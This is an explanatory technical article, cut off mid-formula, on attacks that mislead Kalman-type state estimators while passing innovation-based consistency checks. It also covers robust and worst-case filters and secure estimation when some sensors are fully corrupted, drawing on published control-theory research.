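# Deceptive measurements: attacks that mislead a state estimator while looking statistically normal

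## What does a state estimator do with its measurements?

A state estimator, or filter, is an algorithm that infers a quantity nobody can observe directly, called the latent state, from noisy measurements that depend on it. It updates its estimate as each measurement arrives. Navigation systems estimate a ship's position and velocity this way, and grid operators estimate the flow of power through their lines. Because people and machines act on the estimate, an attacker who can alter the measurements may be able to change those actions. A deceptive perturbation is a change to the measurements that an attacker chooses to distort the estimate or the decision based on it, while keeping the data plausible. Whether data are plausible depends on how filters work and on the tests that engineers run on them.

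### The model and the belief

A filter starts from a state-space model, which consists of two equations:

x' = Ax + w

y = Cx + v

Here x is the state now, x' is the state one time step later and y is the measurement. The matrix A describes how the state evolves, for instance how position changes with velocity. The matrix C describes what the sensors measure, which may be position but not velocity. The process noise w represents disturbances such as gusts of wind, and the measurement noise v represents random sensor error. The standard theory assumes that both are Gaussian with zero mean and known variances, and that they are uncorrelated with each other and across time steps.

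Because of the noise, the filter can't determine x exactly, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the latent state given all the measurements so far. Särkkä and Svensson (2023), in *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing*, write the general Bayesian filter as two alternating steps. The predict step applies the equation for x' to the old belief, which usually spreads it out because w adds uncertainty. The update step applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the predicted belief at each possible x by the probability of the actual reading y given that x, then rescaling the result to sum to one. The current belief contains all the relevant information from the past, so the filter can discard old measurements and do the same amount of work at every step.

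The update treats the measurement y as a sample from the measurement equation. A filter that doesn't allow for any other source of y, such as the ordinary Kalman filter, is a naive estimator.

### The Kalman filter in one dimension

The filter Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960 is the exact Bayesian filter when both equations are linear and all the noise is Gaussian. The belief is then always Gaussian too. In one dimension, it has a mean m, which is the estimate, and a variance p, which is the expected squared error of that estimate. The symbols a and c denote the one-dimensional versions of A and C, and q and r denote the variances of w and v.

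The predict step gives a predicted mean M and a prediction variance P:

M = am

P = a²p + q

Now a measurement y arrives. The filter had predicted cM, and the difference e = y − cM is the innovation. The new estimate is the prediction plus some fraction of the innovation, M + Ke, where K is the gain. It remains to choose K. Reid (2001), in *Estimation II*, a set of lecture notes, does so by minimising the error variance after the update. The error x − (M + Ke) equals (1 − Kc)(x − M) − Kv, and because v has nothing to do with the prediction error, the variances simply add:

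new p = (1 − Kc)²P + K²r

Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives

K = cP / (c²P + r)

and, after substitution, new p = (1 − Kc)P. The gain weighs two sources of doubt against each other. With a nearly perfect sensor (r close to zero) K approaches 1/c, and the estimate jumps to wherever the measurement puts it. With a very noisy sensor K approaches zero and the filter coasts on its prediction.

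The formulas for P, K and p do not include the measurement y. The uncertainty that a Kalman filter computes for its estimate therefore depends only on the model, and an engineer could calculate it before the first reading arrives. Strange readings change the estimate but not its computed error variance.

As an example, take a = 0.9, c = 1 and both noise variances equal to 1. The state might be a vehicle's sideways distance from the centre of its lane, which shrinks by a tenth each step while random disturbances push it about. Without a sensor, the variance V of the state would settle where V = 0.81V + 1, which is at 5.263. If a filter starts with that variance, its gain in the first four updates is 0.840, 0.627, 0.601 and 0.598, so the gain settles quickly. In the steady state, P solves P² − 0.81P − 1 = 0, and the other values follow from P.

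| Quantity in steady state | Value |
|---|---|
| Prediction variance P | 1.484 |
| Innovation variance, P + 1 | 2.484 |
| Gain K | 0.597 |
| Error variance after each update | 0.597 |
| Error variance with no sensor | 5.263 |

If the last estimate was 2, the prediction is 1.8. If the sensor then reads 4, the innovation is 2.2 and the new estimate is 1.8 + 0.597 × 2.2, or about 3.11, which is roughly 60 per cent of the way from the prediction to the reading.

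A policy π is a rule that maps each belief to an action, u = π(belief). For example, a lane-keeping policy might steer back whenever the belief gives more than a 10 per cent chance that the vehicle is over 3 units from the centre on one side. With an error variance of 0.597, it steers back once the estimate passes about 2.01. If the belief were less certain, the same policy would steer back at a smaller estimate. The policy has no access to the state x itself, so a measurement can affect the action only through the belief.

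### Why innovations should look like noise

If the model is right, the innovations have three properties that an engineer can check. Their mean is zero because the prediction is unbiased. Their variance is S = c²P + r, the sum of the prediction's uncertainty and the sensor's. They are also white, meaning uncorrelated over time. Ottersten and Bengtsson explain in *Optimal Filtering* that the innovation is the part of a new measurement that past measurements could not predict, so it is uncorrelated with all of them and with all earlier innovations, which are functions of past measurements. If an earlier innovation did help to predict a later one, the filter would have failed to use some of the information in its past measurements.

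A consistency check raises an alarm when the innovations depart from this pattern. Three are in common use.

The chi-squared test checks the size of the innovation. It computes z = e²/S, the squared innovation divided by its variance, and raises an alarm when z exceeds a threshold. With several sensors the formula becomes z = eᵀS⁻¹e, where S is a matrix. Under the model, z follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean is the number of sensors, so the engineer can choose the threshold to give any desired rate of false alarms. In the running example, a 5 per cent rate requires a threshold of 3.84, so an innovation beyond ±3.09 raises an alarm. The innovation of 2.2 above gives z = 1.95 and passes.

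The test is weak, however, because one reading carries little information. *Online tests of Kalman filter consistency* (Piché, 2014) simulated a moving target with a single position sensor for 100 steps. When the measurement noise had ten times the variance that the filter assumed, z exceeded its upper bound in only 27 per cent of the steps. Sums of z over five consecutive steps exceeded their upper bound 66 per cent of the time.

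Many tracking systems also use z as a gate and discard any measurement that fails, which distorts later checks. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) proves that the surviving innovations still have zero mean but a smaller variance, even when the model is perfect. By the paper's formula, a gate that keeps 95 per cent of readings from one sensor lowers the average z from 1 to about 0.76. A system that tunes its noise settings on the remaining measurements will underestimate the noise, tighten the gate and reject more good data.

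The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is for small shifts that last. It keeps a running total G:

new G = max(0, old G + z − b)

and raises an alarm, then resets G to zero, when G passes a threshold. The constant b drains the total at each step. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, prove that G stays bounded in mean square in normal operation if b is larger than the number of sensors; otherwise false alarms can come from the steady growth of G itself. They then choose the threshold from the tolerable rate of false alarms, which is one over the average number of steps between them.

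Suppose that in the running example something shifts the mean innovation by one standard deviation, 1.576. The chi-squared test at its 5 per cent setting now fires in 17 per cent of steps, which an operator could attribute to chance. But the average of z has doubled from 1 to 2. With b = 1.5, the running total used to fall by half a unit per step on average, before applying the floor at zero. It now rises by half a unit per step, so it will eventually trigger an alarm. Other tests would be quicker if the distribution of the shifted data were known, but Murguia and Ruths avoid relying on them because an adversary can produce any distribution.

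A closely related test averages the innovations themselves, which keeps their sign. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables Using Distributed Deformation Sensing* (2026) describes such a test for detecting disturbances to seabed cables. The average of the last n innovations has a variance of about S/n, so a longer window reduces the noise without reducing a lasting shift. In the running example, the average over 25 steps has a standard deviation of 0.315, so a shift of one unit is more than three standard deviations.

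The third check, the whiteness test, depends on the order of the innovations, not their size. It computes the correlation between each innovation and the one i steps earlier, for a range of lags i. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) explains that for white noise, these correlations are nearly Gaussian around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√N for N samples. Correlations much further from zero than that are evidence against the model.

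*Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (2026) applies a filter to the third wave of COVID-19 in Italy. With 130 daily samples, the 95 per cent band was ±0.172. The innovations for hospital cases and deaths stayed close to the band, while those for vaccinations clearly exceeded it. The paper attributes the failure to the way the filter interpolated its daily inputs, and judges the harm to the estimates negligible. A filter can therefore fail the test and still estimate well. Boozer and McDaniel (1972) also showed, in *On innovation sequence testing of the Kalman filter*, that white innovations are not enough to prove a filter optimal.

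### A distance between distributions

Each of these tests picks out one feature of the data. Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two whole distributions without committing to a test. For probability densities f and g it is

D(f‖g) = ∫ f(y) log [f(y)/g(y)] dy

The divergence D(f‖g) is the average, over readings drawn from f, of the logarithm of each reading's probability under f divided by its probability under g. It is zero if f and g are the same distribution and positive otherwise. It generally differs from D(g‖f).

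The formula reduces to d²/(2S) for two Gaussians with the same variance S and means d apart. A one-unit shift in the running example's innovations therefore gives a divergence of 0.201 per step. The divergences add up over independent readings, reaching about 2 after ten steps, so small shifts become easier to detect as more readings come in.

### What the checks leave out

Measuring the actual error of an estimate requires the true state, which engineers can get from a simulation or sometimes from a better instrument. A system in service usually has neither. Innovation tests don't need the true state, and *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) points out that the filter already computes everything the chi-squared test requires. However, these tests all compare data with a model, so they don't measure how far the estimate is from the true state.

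An attacker can exploit that gap, but a faulty sensor is enough to show it. Suppose the sensor in the running example permanently reads 3 units too high. The first bad reading shifts the innovation by the full 3 units and may well set off an alarm. If it does not, the filter starts to follow the sensor, and its predictions soon absorb most of the offset. Once the filter settles, its estimate is wrong by 2.81 on average, more than three and a half times the standard deviation it calculates for its own error. Yet the mean innovation is off by only 0.47, and the chi-squared test fires in 6 per cent of steps, up from 5 per cent before the fault. A cumulative or averaging test could still find the fault in perhaps a hundred steps, but only because a = 0.9 keeps pulling the predicted state back towards zero, away from the sensor's readings. With a = 1, the offset would disappear from the innovations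 once the filter had settled, and no test on them could then reveal it, however long it ran.

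## What do filters built for outliers and wrong models protect against?

The Kalman filter is optimal only if its model is right. Robust filters are slightly less accurate when the model is right but make smaller errors when it fails. Most of them guard against one of two unintentional failures: outliers, which are rare measurements far from what the model predicts, or model mismatch, which is a lasting difference between the filter's model and the process that generates the data.

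### Outliers

*Robust Filtering* (Chughtai, 2024) describes outliers as sudden, sporadic surges in the measurements, which engineers generally model as having zero mean. They have causes such as degrading sensors and communication failures. Chughtai separates them from biases, which have a non-zero mean and causes such as miscalibration or clock errors. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (Duran-Martin, 2025) gives an example of outliers from finance: a series of Dow Jones returns with erroneous data points at the beginning of 2021 and of 2023.

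The classical description of such data is Peter Huber's contamination model:

true density = (1 − ε)f(y) + εg(y)

Here f is the distribution that the filter assumes, ε is a small probability, and g can be any distribution. Reimann and Reich (2026) point out in *Robust Ensemble Kalman Filtering Under Observation Noise Misspecification* that this model treats f as accurate apart from occasional influential readings. An alternative is to assume a single distribution with heavy tails, such as Student's t-distribution. The t-distribution is equivalent to Gaussian noise whose variance changes at random from one reading to the next, so most readings are ordinary and a few are very large.

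Before applying Bayes' rule, Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, raise the probability of the reading to a power W², a weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the innovation e grows:

W² = 1 / (1 + e²/h²)

The engineer chooses the threshold h. With Gaussian noise, the change amounts to replacing the sensor's noise variance r with r/W², so the gain becomes

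K = cP / (c²P + r/W²)

and the rest of the Kalman filter stays the same. A surprising reading counts as if it came from a noisier sensor. The table compares the two filters in the lane-keeping example, where P = 1.484 and r = 1, with h set to 3.

| Innovation | Weight W² | Shift in the Kalman estimate | Shift in the weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
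| 2.2 | 0.65 | 1.31 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 2.99 | 1.41 |
| 20 | 0.022 | 11.95 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 29.87 | 0.26 |

The Kalman filter's shift grows in proportion to the innovation. The weighted filter's shift never exceeds about 1.41 and falls back towards zero for very large innovations.

Duran-Martin and colleagues prove this kind of robustness with the posterior influence function. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the belief after a contaminated reading and the belief after the honest reading it replaced. In the Kalman filter, the two beliefs have the same variance p and their means differ by K times the contamination, which gives

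influence = K² × (contamination)² / 2p

This influence grows without limit, so a single bad reading can distort the estimate by any amount. In the example, a contamination of 10 units has an influence of about 30.

For the weighted filter, the proof requires both W² and W² times the size of the reading to stay bounded. Both do here because W² shrinks like 1/e², faster than the reading grows. As the reading goes to infinity, the belief returns to the prediction, as if no reading had arrived. If the honest reading would have matched the prediction, the influence in the example peaks at about 1.77, when the contaminated innovation is near 5, and then declines towards 0.29. The theorem covers only one reading at a time, so it doesn't limit the combined effect of a hundred readings that each push the estimate slightly in the same direction.

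The experiments match the theory. Duran-Martin and colleagues first simulated 500 runs of an object moving in two dimensions, each 1,000 steps long. In one version, the measurement noise followed a very heavy-tailed t-distribution with 2.01 degrees of freedom. In the other, each reading had a 5 per cent chance of being centred on twice the true position. The weighted filter tracked the object well in both versions, while the Kalman filter did not in either. An older robust filter that classifies each reading as good or bad tracked it well only in the second version, where it took 3.7 times as long as the Kalman filter. The weighted filter was as fast as the Kalman filter.

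In another experiment the latent state was the set of weights in a small neural network, and the researchers replaced a tenth of the training targets with random numbers between −50 and 50. On one dataset, the ordinary filter's error was three times that of the weighted filter. Two older robust filters were about as accurate as the weighted one but 6 and 12 times slower.

Some filters reject surprising readings entirely, giving each reading a weight of either 0 or 1. In the tracking experiment, this version wrongly rejected about 7 per cent of readings, which gave its errors a longer tail.

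Outliers also damage a filter's estimate of its own uncertainty. Reimann and Reich tested an ensemble Kalman filter, which uses a set of sample states to represent its estimate and uncertainty, on a 40-variable model of the atmosphere. They contaminated up to a quarter of the readings with errors up to 27.5 times the normal size. With clean data, the ordinary filter's 90 per cent intervals contained the true value 92 per cent of the time. Across all the levels of contamination, the median share was 12 per cent. The weighted filter's intervals stayed at 98 per cent, and those of Reimann and Reich's new filter at 91 per cent.

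But in their simpler tracking experiment, both robust filters did worst when the contamination was frequent but moderate. These errors were too small for the filters to give them a low weight and too frequent to average out quickly, even though they were random and had zero mean.

### Wrong models

Suppose the model assumes that a vehicle drives straight, but the vehicle turns. No one has tampered with the readings, yet they move further and further from the predictions. The simplest remedy is to inflate the covariance, which means setting the process noise higher than the engineer thinks it is. In the lane-keeping example, raising q from 1 to 4 increases the steady-state gain from 0.60 to 0.82, so the filter follows its sensor more closely.

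After a surprising reading, a filter built for outliers stays near its prediction, while a filter built for a wrong model of motion does the opposite and moves towards the reading. A single innovation, the difference between the reading and the prediction, isn't enough to tell which response is right.

In *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering*, Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates (2026) simulated a 60-variable atmospheric model in which the driving force sometimes switched to a pattern missing from the filters' models. Two filters that reject outliers did worse than the ordinary extended Kalman filter, the standard version for nonlinear systems. Once the true state had moved away from the prediction, the outlier-rejecting filters discarded one valid reading after another, so their estimates were slow to catch up. Down-weighting can remove an occasional error, but it leaves a filter with no data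 to correct its estimate if every reading looks like an outlier.

Shen and colleagues propose a filter that increases its uncertainty after a surprising reading. The ordinary update scores a candidate belief by averaging the logarithm of the reading's probability over the possible states. Their update takes the logarithm of the average probability instead, so the score measures how well the belief as a whole predicts the reading. A wide belief can then score better than a narrow one centred on the wrong place. After the first odd reading, the estimate moves no further than a Kalman filter's would, but the variance increases. The larger variance raises the gain for the next reading, so the filter catches up quickly if the change was real.

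In the tracking tests, this filter did best when the object changed velocity without warning, and the weighted-likelihood filter did best when only the measurement noise was wrong. The new filter took 10 to 20 times as long to run as a Kalman filter. It also cannot distinguish a real manoeuvre from a series of false readings that agree with one another, because both produce the same data.

Reimann and Reich conclude that methods based strictly on rejecting observations are only suitable when reliable observations are plentiful. A chaotic system amplifies small errors between readings, so the filter needs a steady supply of information to correct them.

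### Filters designed for the worst case

Inflating the covariance requires a guess about which part of the model is wrong. H-infinity filters avoid that guess by dropping the assumption that disturbances are random. They allow w and v to be any sequences at all and guarantee a limit on the total squared error:

Σ(x − x̂)² ≤ γ² (Σw²/q + Σv²/r)

Here x̂ is the estimate, and the sums, which engineers call energies, run over all time steps. *Worst-case Prediction Performance Analysis of the Kalman Filter* (2016) defines the filter's H-infinity norm as the largest possible energy gain from the disturbances to the error. A smaller γ gives a stronger guarantee, but no filter can meet it when γ is below some value. *Reinforcement Solver for H-infinity Filter with Bounded Noise* (2020) writes the problem as a zero-sum game. One player chooses the disturbances to make the error as large as possible,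 with a penalty of γ² for each unit of disturbance energy, and the other chooses the estimate.

A filter designed for the worst case can do poorly in ordinary conditions. *Risk averse deterministic Kalman filters for uncertain dynamical systems* (2025) therefore treats robustness as a scale, with a filter that minimises the expected energy at one end and one that minimises the worst-case energy at the other. *Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering over Finite and Infinite Horizon* (2024) describes another compromise, regret-optimal filters, which minimise the largest excess error compared with a clairvoyant estimator, so unavoidable errors are not counted.

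Distributionally robust filters assume that the noise is random but its distribution is uncertain. The designer draws a ball around the nominal distribution and looks for the filter with the smallest worst-case mean squared error over the distributions in the ball. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering* (2018) measures the ball's radius in Wasserstein distance, and a larger radius reflects more distrust of the model. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If two distributions have the same shape and their means are d apart, the distance is d. The paper proves that, for normal distributions, the best filter and the worst distribution form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

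Kullback-Leibler divergence can also define the ball. *Robust State Space Filtering under Incremental Model Perturbations* (Levy and Nikoukhah, 2010) allows the model to deviate by up to a fixed divergence at each time step. In the paper's simulations, the resulting filter did much better than the Kalman filter under the worst allowed model and only slightly worse under the nominal one. However, this ball leaves out some plausible errors because it contains only distributions that cover the same set of values as the nominal one. A Wasserstein ball around a continuous distribution can also include discrete distributions.

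### How a deceiver differs

The table compares these models of error with a deceptive perturbation.

| | Outlier | Model mismatch | Worst-case filter | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the perturbation? | Nobody; it is accidental | Nobody; the model left something out | An imaginary opponent of the designer | An attacker |
| What do they know? | – | – | The model and the filter | Possibly the model, the filter, the checks and the policy |
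| What do they want? | – | – | The largest estimation error | A useful false estimate or action, without an alarm |
| What limits them? | Outliers are rare | The real process, which the sensors still measure honestly | Energy, or distance from the nominal distribution | The data must look plausible |

The difference in limits matters most for outlier filters. Huber's model limits how often errors occur but not their size. A deceiver may be able to alter every reading, but must keep the changes small enough to look normal. (Research on corrupted sensors instead assumes that an adversary completely controls a few sensors.) An attacker can also choose errors that all have the same sign, whereas random errors with zero mean tend to cancel over time.

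This problem is worse when an attacker can work out what the filter will predict. The weight W² is a simple function of the innovation, so the attacker can calculate the weight of a false reading before sending it. In the table of shifts above, an innovation of 1 moves the estimate more than twice as far as an innovation of 50. It also keeps 90 per cent of its weight and is smaller than the innovation's normal standard deviation of 1.576.

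This can happen even without an attacker, as with the sensor that permanently reads 3 units too high. The weighted filter halves the weight of an innovation of 3, which slows the effect of the first few readings, but its estimate still drifts almost as far as the Kalman filter's. By then the mean innovation is only about half a unit, which gets a weight of 0.97, so the filter provides almost no protection.

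Some robust filters even increase the weight of readings close to the prediction. Reimann and Reich's filter multiplies a reading's precision, the inverse of its noise variance, by a factor between 0 and 2. With one sensor and their default setting, the factor is above 1 whenever the innovation is smaller than its standard deviation. This is sensible against outliers, since it recovers some of the information that the filter loses elsewhere. But it also gives a false reading close to the prediction more weight than a Kalman filter would.

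Filters for model mismatch can be deceived for a different reason. They are designed to follow persistent deviations, on the assumption that the readings contain real information about the model's errors. With the inflated process noise from the earlier example, a false innovation moves the estimate by 82 per cent of the innovation's size instead of 60 per cent.

### Does a worst-case filter already contain an attacker?

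H-infinity and distributionally robust filters are designed against an opponent who knows the filter and tries to maximise its error. As long as a real attack stays within the limits that the designer assumed, it can't do more harm than this worst case. The guarantee covers both deliberate and accidental disturbances, so the designer doesn't need to know the attacker's motives.

However, these limits differ from the ones an attacker must stay within to avoid detection. An H-infinity filter's guarantee allows the error to grow with the energy of the disturbance. Ignoring ordinary noise, a permanent offset of 3 units in the example adds 9 units of energy per step, so with γ = 1 the guarantee allows a root-mean-square error of 3. The ordinary Kalman filter's error of 2.81 under this fault would already satisfy it. An attacker whose data keep passing the checks has no reason to stop, so the total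 energy can keep growing.

Wasserstein distance has a similar problem because it measures the size of a shift without regard to noise. A shift of one unit always has a Wasserstein distance of 1. Its Kullback-Leibler divergence is only 0.201 per reading in the example, but if the innovation variance were 0.01, the divergence would be 50 and almost any test would catch the shift. The same Wasserstein ball can therefore contain both nearly invisible and obvious attacks, and the filter is designed to handle both. The H-infinity opponent is closely related. In control problems, *Minimax control of ambiguous linear stochastic systems using the Wasserstein metric* (2020) shows that the worst H-infinity disturbance is the mean of the worst distribution in its Wasserstein method.

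The objection is stronger for filters that use a Kullback-Leibler ball, because that divergence does measure how easily one can tell two distributions apart. The opponent in Levy and Nikoukhah comes closest to a deceiver, but it picks the worst model for the current step without planning ahead, and it gets a fresh allowance of divergence at every step. These allowances add up, so one small enough to hide a single altered reading may not hide a hundred, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to plan for the whole attack.

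These opponents all maximise squared error instead of trying to change a particular decision, and squared error may have little to do with what an attacker wants. For example, the lane-keeping policy steers back once the estimate passes 2.01. Suppose an unaltered reading would put the estimate at 1.9. Adding 0.2 to the reading moves the Kalman estimate to 2.02, so the vehicle steers when it would otherwise have carried on. The extra error is 0.12, or 0.014 when squared, compared with a normal error variance of 0.597. Preventing it would therefore do almost nothing to reduce the worst squared error, which is what the filter is designed to minimise.

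## What can be guaranteed when some sensors are fully corrupted?

In the corrupted-sensor model used in research on secure state estimation, an attacker controls a limited number of sensors or readings but can set them to any value, plausible or not. The guarantees hold for any attack within that limit, however clever it is.

### Three sensors, one attacked

Suppose three noiseless sensors measure the same quantity and an attacker controls one of them. If they read 10, 10 and 14, the true value must be 10, because any other value would require at least two false readings. If there were only two sensors, reading 10 and 14, either could be the attacked one. More readings from the same two sensors wouldn't help, because the attacker can keep reporting a false value that changes just as the true one would.

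*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) generalises this example to any linear system without noise. An attacker can change the readings of up to s sensors by any amount, and the estimator doesn't know which sensors these are. The set of attacked sensors stays fixed, which Fawzi and colleagues consider realistic when taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state.

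### How many sensors are enough?

Let z be the difference between two possible states. A sensor registers z if its readings would differ between the two states at some point in a window of T steps. The estimator can always recover the true state if and only if more than 2s sensors register every nonzero z:

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2s

Here supp(·) is the set of sensors with a nonzero entry, and the bars count the sensors in the combined set.

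To see why the condition is necessary, suppose only 2s sensors give different readings in state x and state x + z, and split them into two groups of s. In one scenario the true state is x, and the attacker makes the first group report what it would under x + z. In the other the true state is x + z, and the attacker makes the second group report what it would under x. All the readings are the same in both scenarios, so no algorithm can determine which state is the true one.

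The condition is also sufficient. If two different states could both be consistent with the same readings, each with at most s attacked sensors, then only the sensors in those two attacked sets, at most 2s in total, could register the difference between the states. This contradicts the condition.

Later papers call this condition 2s-sparse observability, meaning that the remaining sensors still determine the state after any 2s sensors are removed. It can hold only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors, but an intact majority isn't always enough. Suppose a vehicle has two position sensors and three speedometers, and the attacker controls one sensor. Four of the five are intact, but the speedometers can't reveal the starting position, so if the two position sensors give conflicting positions, the estimator can't tell which is right. Three position sensors would be enough without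 any speedometers, because successive positions also reveal the speed.

### Searching for the intact sensors

The direct method tries every subset of p − s sensors, where p is the total number. For each subset, the algorithm looks for a state that explains all its readings over the window and discards the subset if there is none. It always keeps a subset containing only intact sensors. It may keep others, but under 2s-sparse observability they give the same answer, because each includes at least p − 2s intact sensors, which are enough to determine the state.

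For p sensors with s attacked, the number of subsets is p!/(s!(p − s)!). That is 3 for three sensors with one attacked, 15,504 for twenty with five attacked, and about 848 million for forty with ten attacked. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the system. The same difficulty arises in many control problems where the goal is to find a solution with few nonzero entries, which here means an attack on few sensors. *Sparsity in control problems*, a survey by Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026), explains that engineers usually either minimise the sum of the entries' absolute values, which is easier than minimising the number of nonzero entries, or use greedy searches.

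Estimators based on absolute values can limit the damage without identifying the attacked sensors. If every sensor measures the state directly, minimising the sum of absolute residuals gives the median reading. If two of three sensors are intact and read 9.8 and 10.1, the median stays between those values whatever the third sensor reports. Least squares gives the mean, and a false reading of 1,000 would move it to about 340.

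Han, Mo and Xie (2015), in *Convex Optimization Based State Estimation against Sparse Integrity Attacks*, explain the difference between least squares and absolute values in terms of force. Each sensor pulls the estimate towards its own reading. In least squares, the pull grows without limit as the residual grows, but with absolute values it has a maximum. The error stays bounded if, in every direction, the maximum combined pull of the intact sensors exceeds that of the attacked ones. The bound is nonzero and depends only on the noise, not on the true state.

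This protection need not reduce accuracy when there is no attack. Xu, Liu and Mo split the Kalman filter into one local estimator per sensor and combine the results by convex optimisation. Their estimate equals the Kalman filter's when all sensors are intact, and its error is bounded when the attacker controls fewer than half of them.

A faster exact method splits the state into pieces that evolve independently, one for each eigenvalue of A. Every sensor that can observe a piece estimates it separately, and the method takes the majority estimate. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* that this takes polynomial time if each piece is observable from at least 2s + 1 sensors. This requirement is generally stricter than 2s-sparse observability, although the two are equivalent if each eigenvalue has only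 one independent eigenvector. The vote also requires intact sensors to agree exactly, so the method does not yet cover measurement noise.

### Adding noise

With noise, even intact sensors disagree slightly. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation*, run a separate Kalman filter for each subset of p − s sensors. They accept a subset if, for every sensor in it, the average squared difference between the readings and the filter's predictions is no larger than the model implies:

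average of (y − cx̂)² ≤ c²P + r + ε

Here P is the prediction variance of a filter that uses that subset when there is no attack, r is the sensor's noise variance, and ε is a small tolerance that can shrink as the window gets longer.

If fewer than half of the sensors are under attack, an accepted subset must contain at least one intact sensor, though it may also contain attacked ones. For a one-dimensional state, one intact sensor is enough to limit the estimation error. Its residual is c times the filter's prediction error plus the sensor's own noise. The attacker can't know that noise in advance, so over a long window the average squared residual approaches c² times the average squared error, plus r. If the subset passes the test, the average squared error is therefore at most about P, whatever the attacked sensors reported. Mishra and colleagues extend the result to multidimensional states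 under the sparse observability condition.

For example, let three sensors measure a random walk, with all noise variances equal to 1. The prediction variance is 1.264 with all three sensors and 1.366 with two, so protecting against one attacked sensor raises the variance by only about 8%. No estimator can guarantee less than 1.366, because the attacker could make the third sensor report only zeros, which carry no information.

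However, this guarantee applies to an average over a long window, and an attacker may need only one bad estimate. Suppose the algorithm has accepted a pair that includes the attacked sensor. A single reading 3 units too high moves the estimate by 1.1, almost twice its normal standard deviation of 0.6. Over 1,000 steps, that reading adds only 0.009 to the sensor's average squared residual, which varies by about 0.11 by chance.

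### When too many sensors are under attack

If the 2s condition fails, the readings may be consistent with more than one state. The table shows the three possibilities for noiseless linear systems, with position sensors as an example.

| The sensors still determine the state after removing any… | States consistent with the readings | Example with one attacked sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 2s sensors | One | Three position sensors |
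| s sensors, but not any 2s | A finite number | Two position sensors |
| Fewer than s sensors | Possibly infinitely many | One position sensor |

A controller can still be safe if it chooses an action that is safe for every state on a finite list of candidates. Tan and colleagues use a safety filter, which changes the controller's proposed action as little as possible while keeping every candidate state within the safe region. In their fast version, for each piece of the state, the filter considers only candidate values with a minimum number of votes. It then guards against the worst candidate for each piece, without checking whether these worst cases could occur together. This avoids a search that grows exponentially with the number of pieces, but makes the controller more cautious than necessary.

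In one simulation, an unstable system had eleven sensors, five of them attacked. Nine sensors could observe each piece of the state, and a candidate value needed four votes. An attacker therefore had to make at least four sensors report the same false value, and could add at most one false candidate per piece. The system left the safe region without protection but stayed inside with the fast filter, which kept a wider margin than filters that computed the exact list.

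*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to nonlinear systems. The simulated vehicle had five sensors, which measured its two position coordinates, its heading, and its distance and bearing from a fixed point. The attacker controlled both coordinate sensors and made them report a consistent trajectory that started with a slightly different heading. A remote controller that used only those two sensors steered the vehicle out of its permitted band, while the vehicle appeared to follow the intended path. The safety filter used all five sensors and kept the vehicle inside the band.

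The nonlinear paper also allows for bounded disturbances. If any p − 2s intact sensors can locate the state to within a distance δ, every surviving candidate lies within 4δ of the truth. The weaker condition, which requires only that removing any s sensors is harmless, does not bound the distance between candidates. The controller may then have no safe action. For example, if one candidate places a vehicle at the left edge of a road heading left and another places it at the right edge heading right, there may be no steering command that would keep it on the road in both cases.

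Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, argues that an estimator can recover the state even when more than half of the sensors are under attack, but the main theorem shows only that the true state is in a finite list. To identify it, Liu looks for a value that several subsets of sensors share. Coordinated attackers can defeat this method, although Liu concludes that doing so would be very hard. If three of five position sensors report the same false trajectory, the list contains the true state twice and the false one three times. This agrees with the proof by Fawzi and colleagues that recovery is impossible in such cases.

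When an estimator must still give a single answer, one approach is to minimize its expected loss under the worst possible attack. Mo and Sinopoli (2015) do this in *Secure Estimation in the Presence of Integrity Attacks* for a state that is a single number, where an attacker who knows the state can alter up to l of the m measurements. If l is at least m/2, the best estimator ignores every measurement and relies only on prior information, which the attacker cannot change. Any rule that used the measurements would let the attacker move the estimate. If l is less than m/2, the best estimator combines m!/((2l)!(m − 2l)!) local estimators, which is three for three measurements with one attacked.

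The lane-keeping example has only one sensor, so this rule would discard its readings if an attacker might control it. The error variance would then be 5.263, compared with 0.597 when the sensor is trustworthy. Discarding the readings is the best choice against an attack that is certain and unlimited, but it sacrifices much accuracy if attacks are rare or the attacker has to keep the data plausible.

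### Corrupting moments instead of sensors

*Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) limits how often the attacker can act rather than how many sensors the attacker controls, so its result applies even to a system with one sensor. At each time step, the attacker gains control of the whole measurement with probability η, independently of the other steps. The attacker knows the true trajectory and all the true readings, including future ones, and can replace the corrupted readings with any values. The estimator doesn't know which steps are corrupted. As in Huber's contamination model, the corrupted readings are selected at random, but here the attacker can coordinate their values.

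The benchmark is an ideal estimator that knows which readings are clean and ignores the rest. In one dimension, it chooses the trajectory x̂ that minimises

L = (1/T) [ Σ(y − cx̂)²/r + Σŵ²/q + x̂₀²/R² ]

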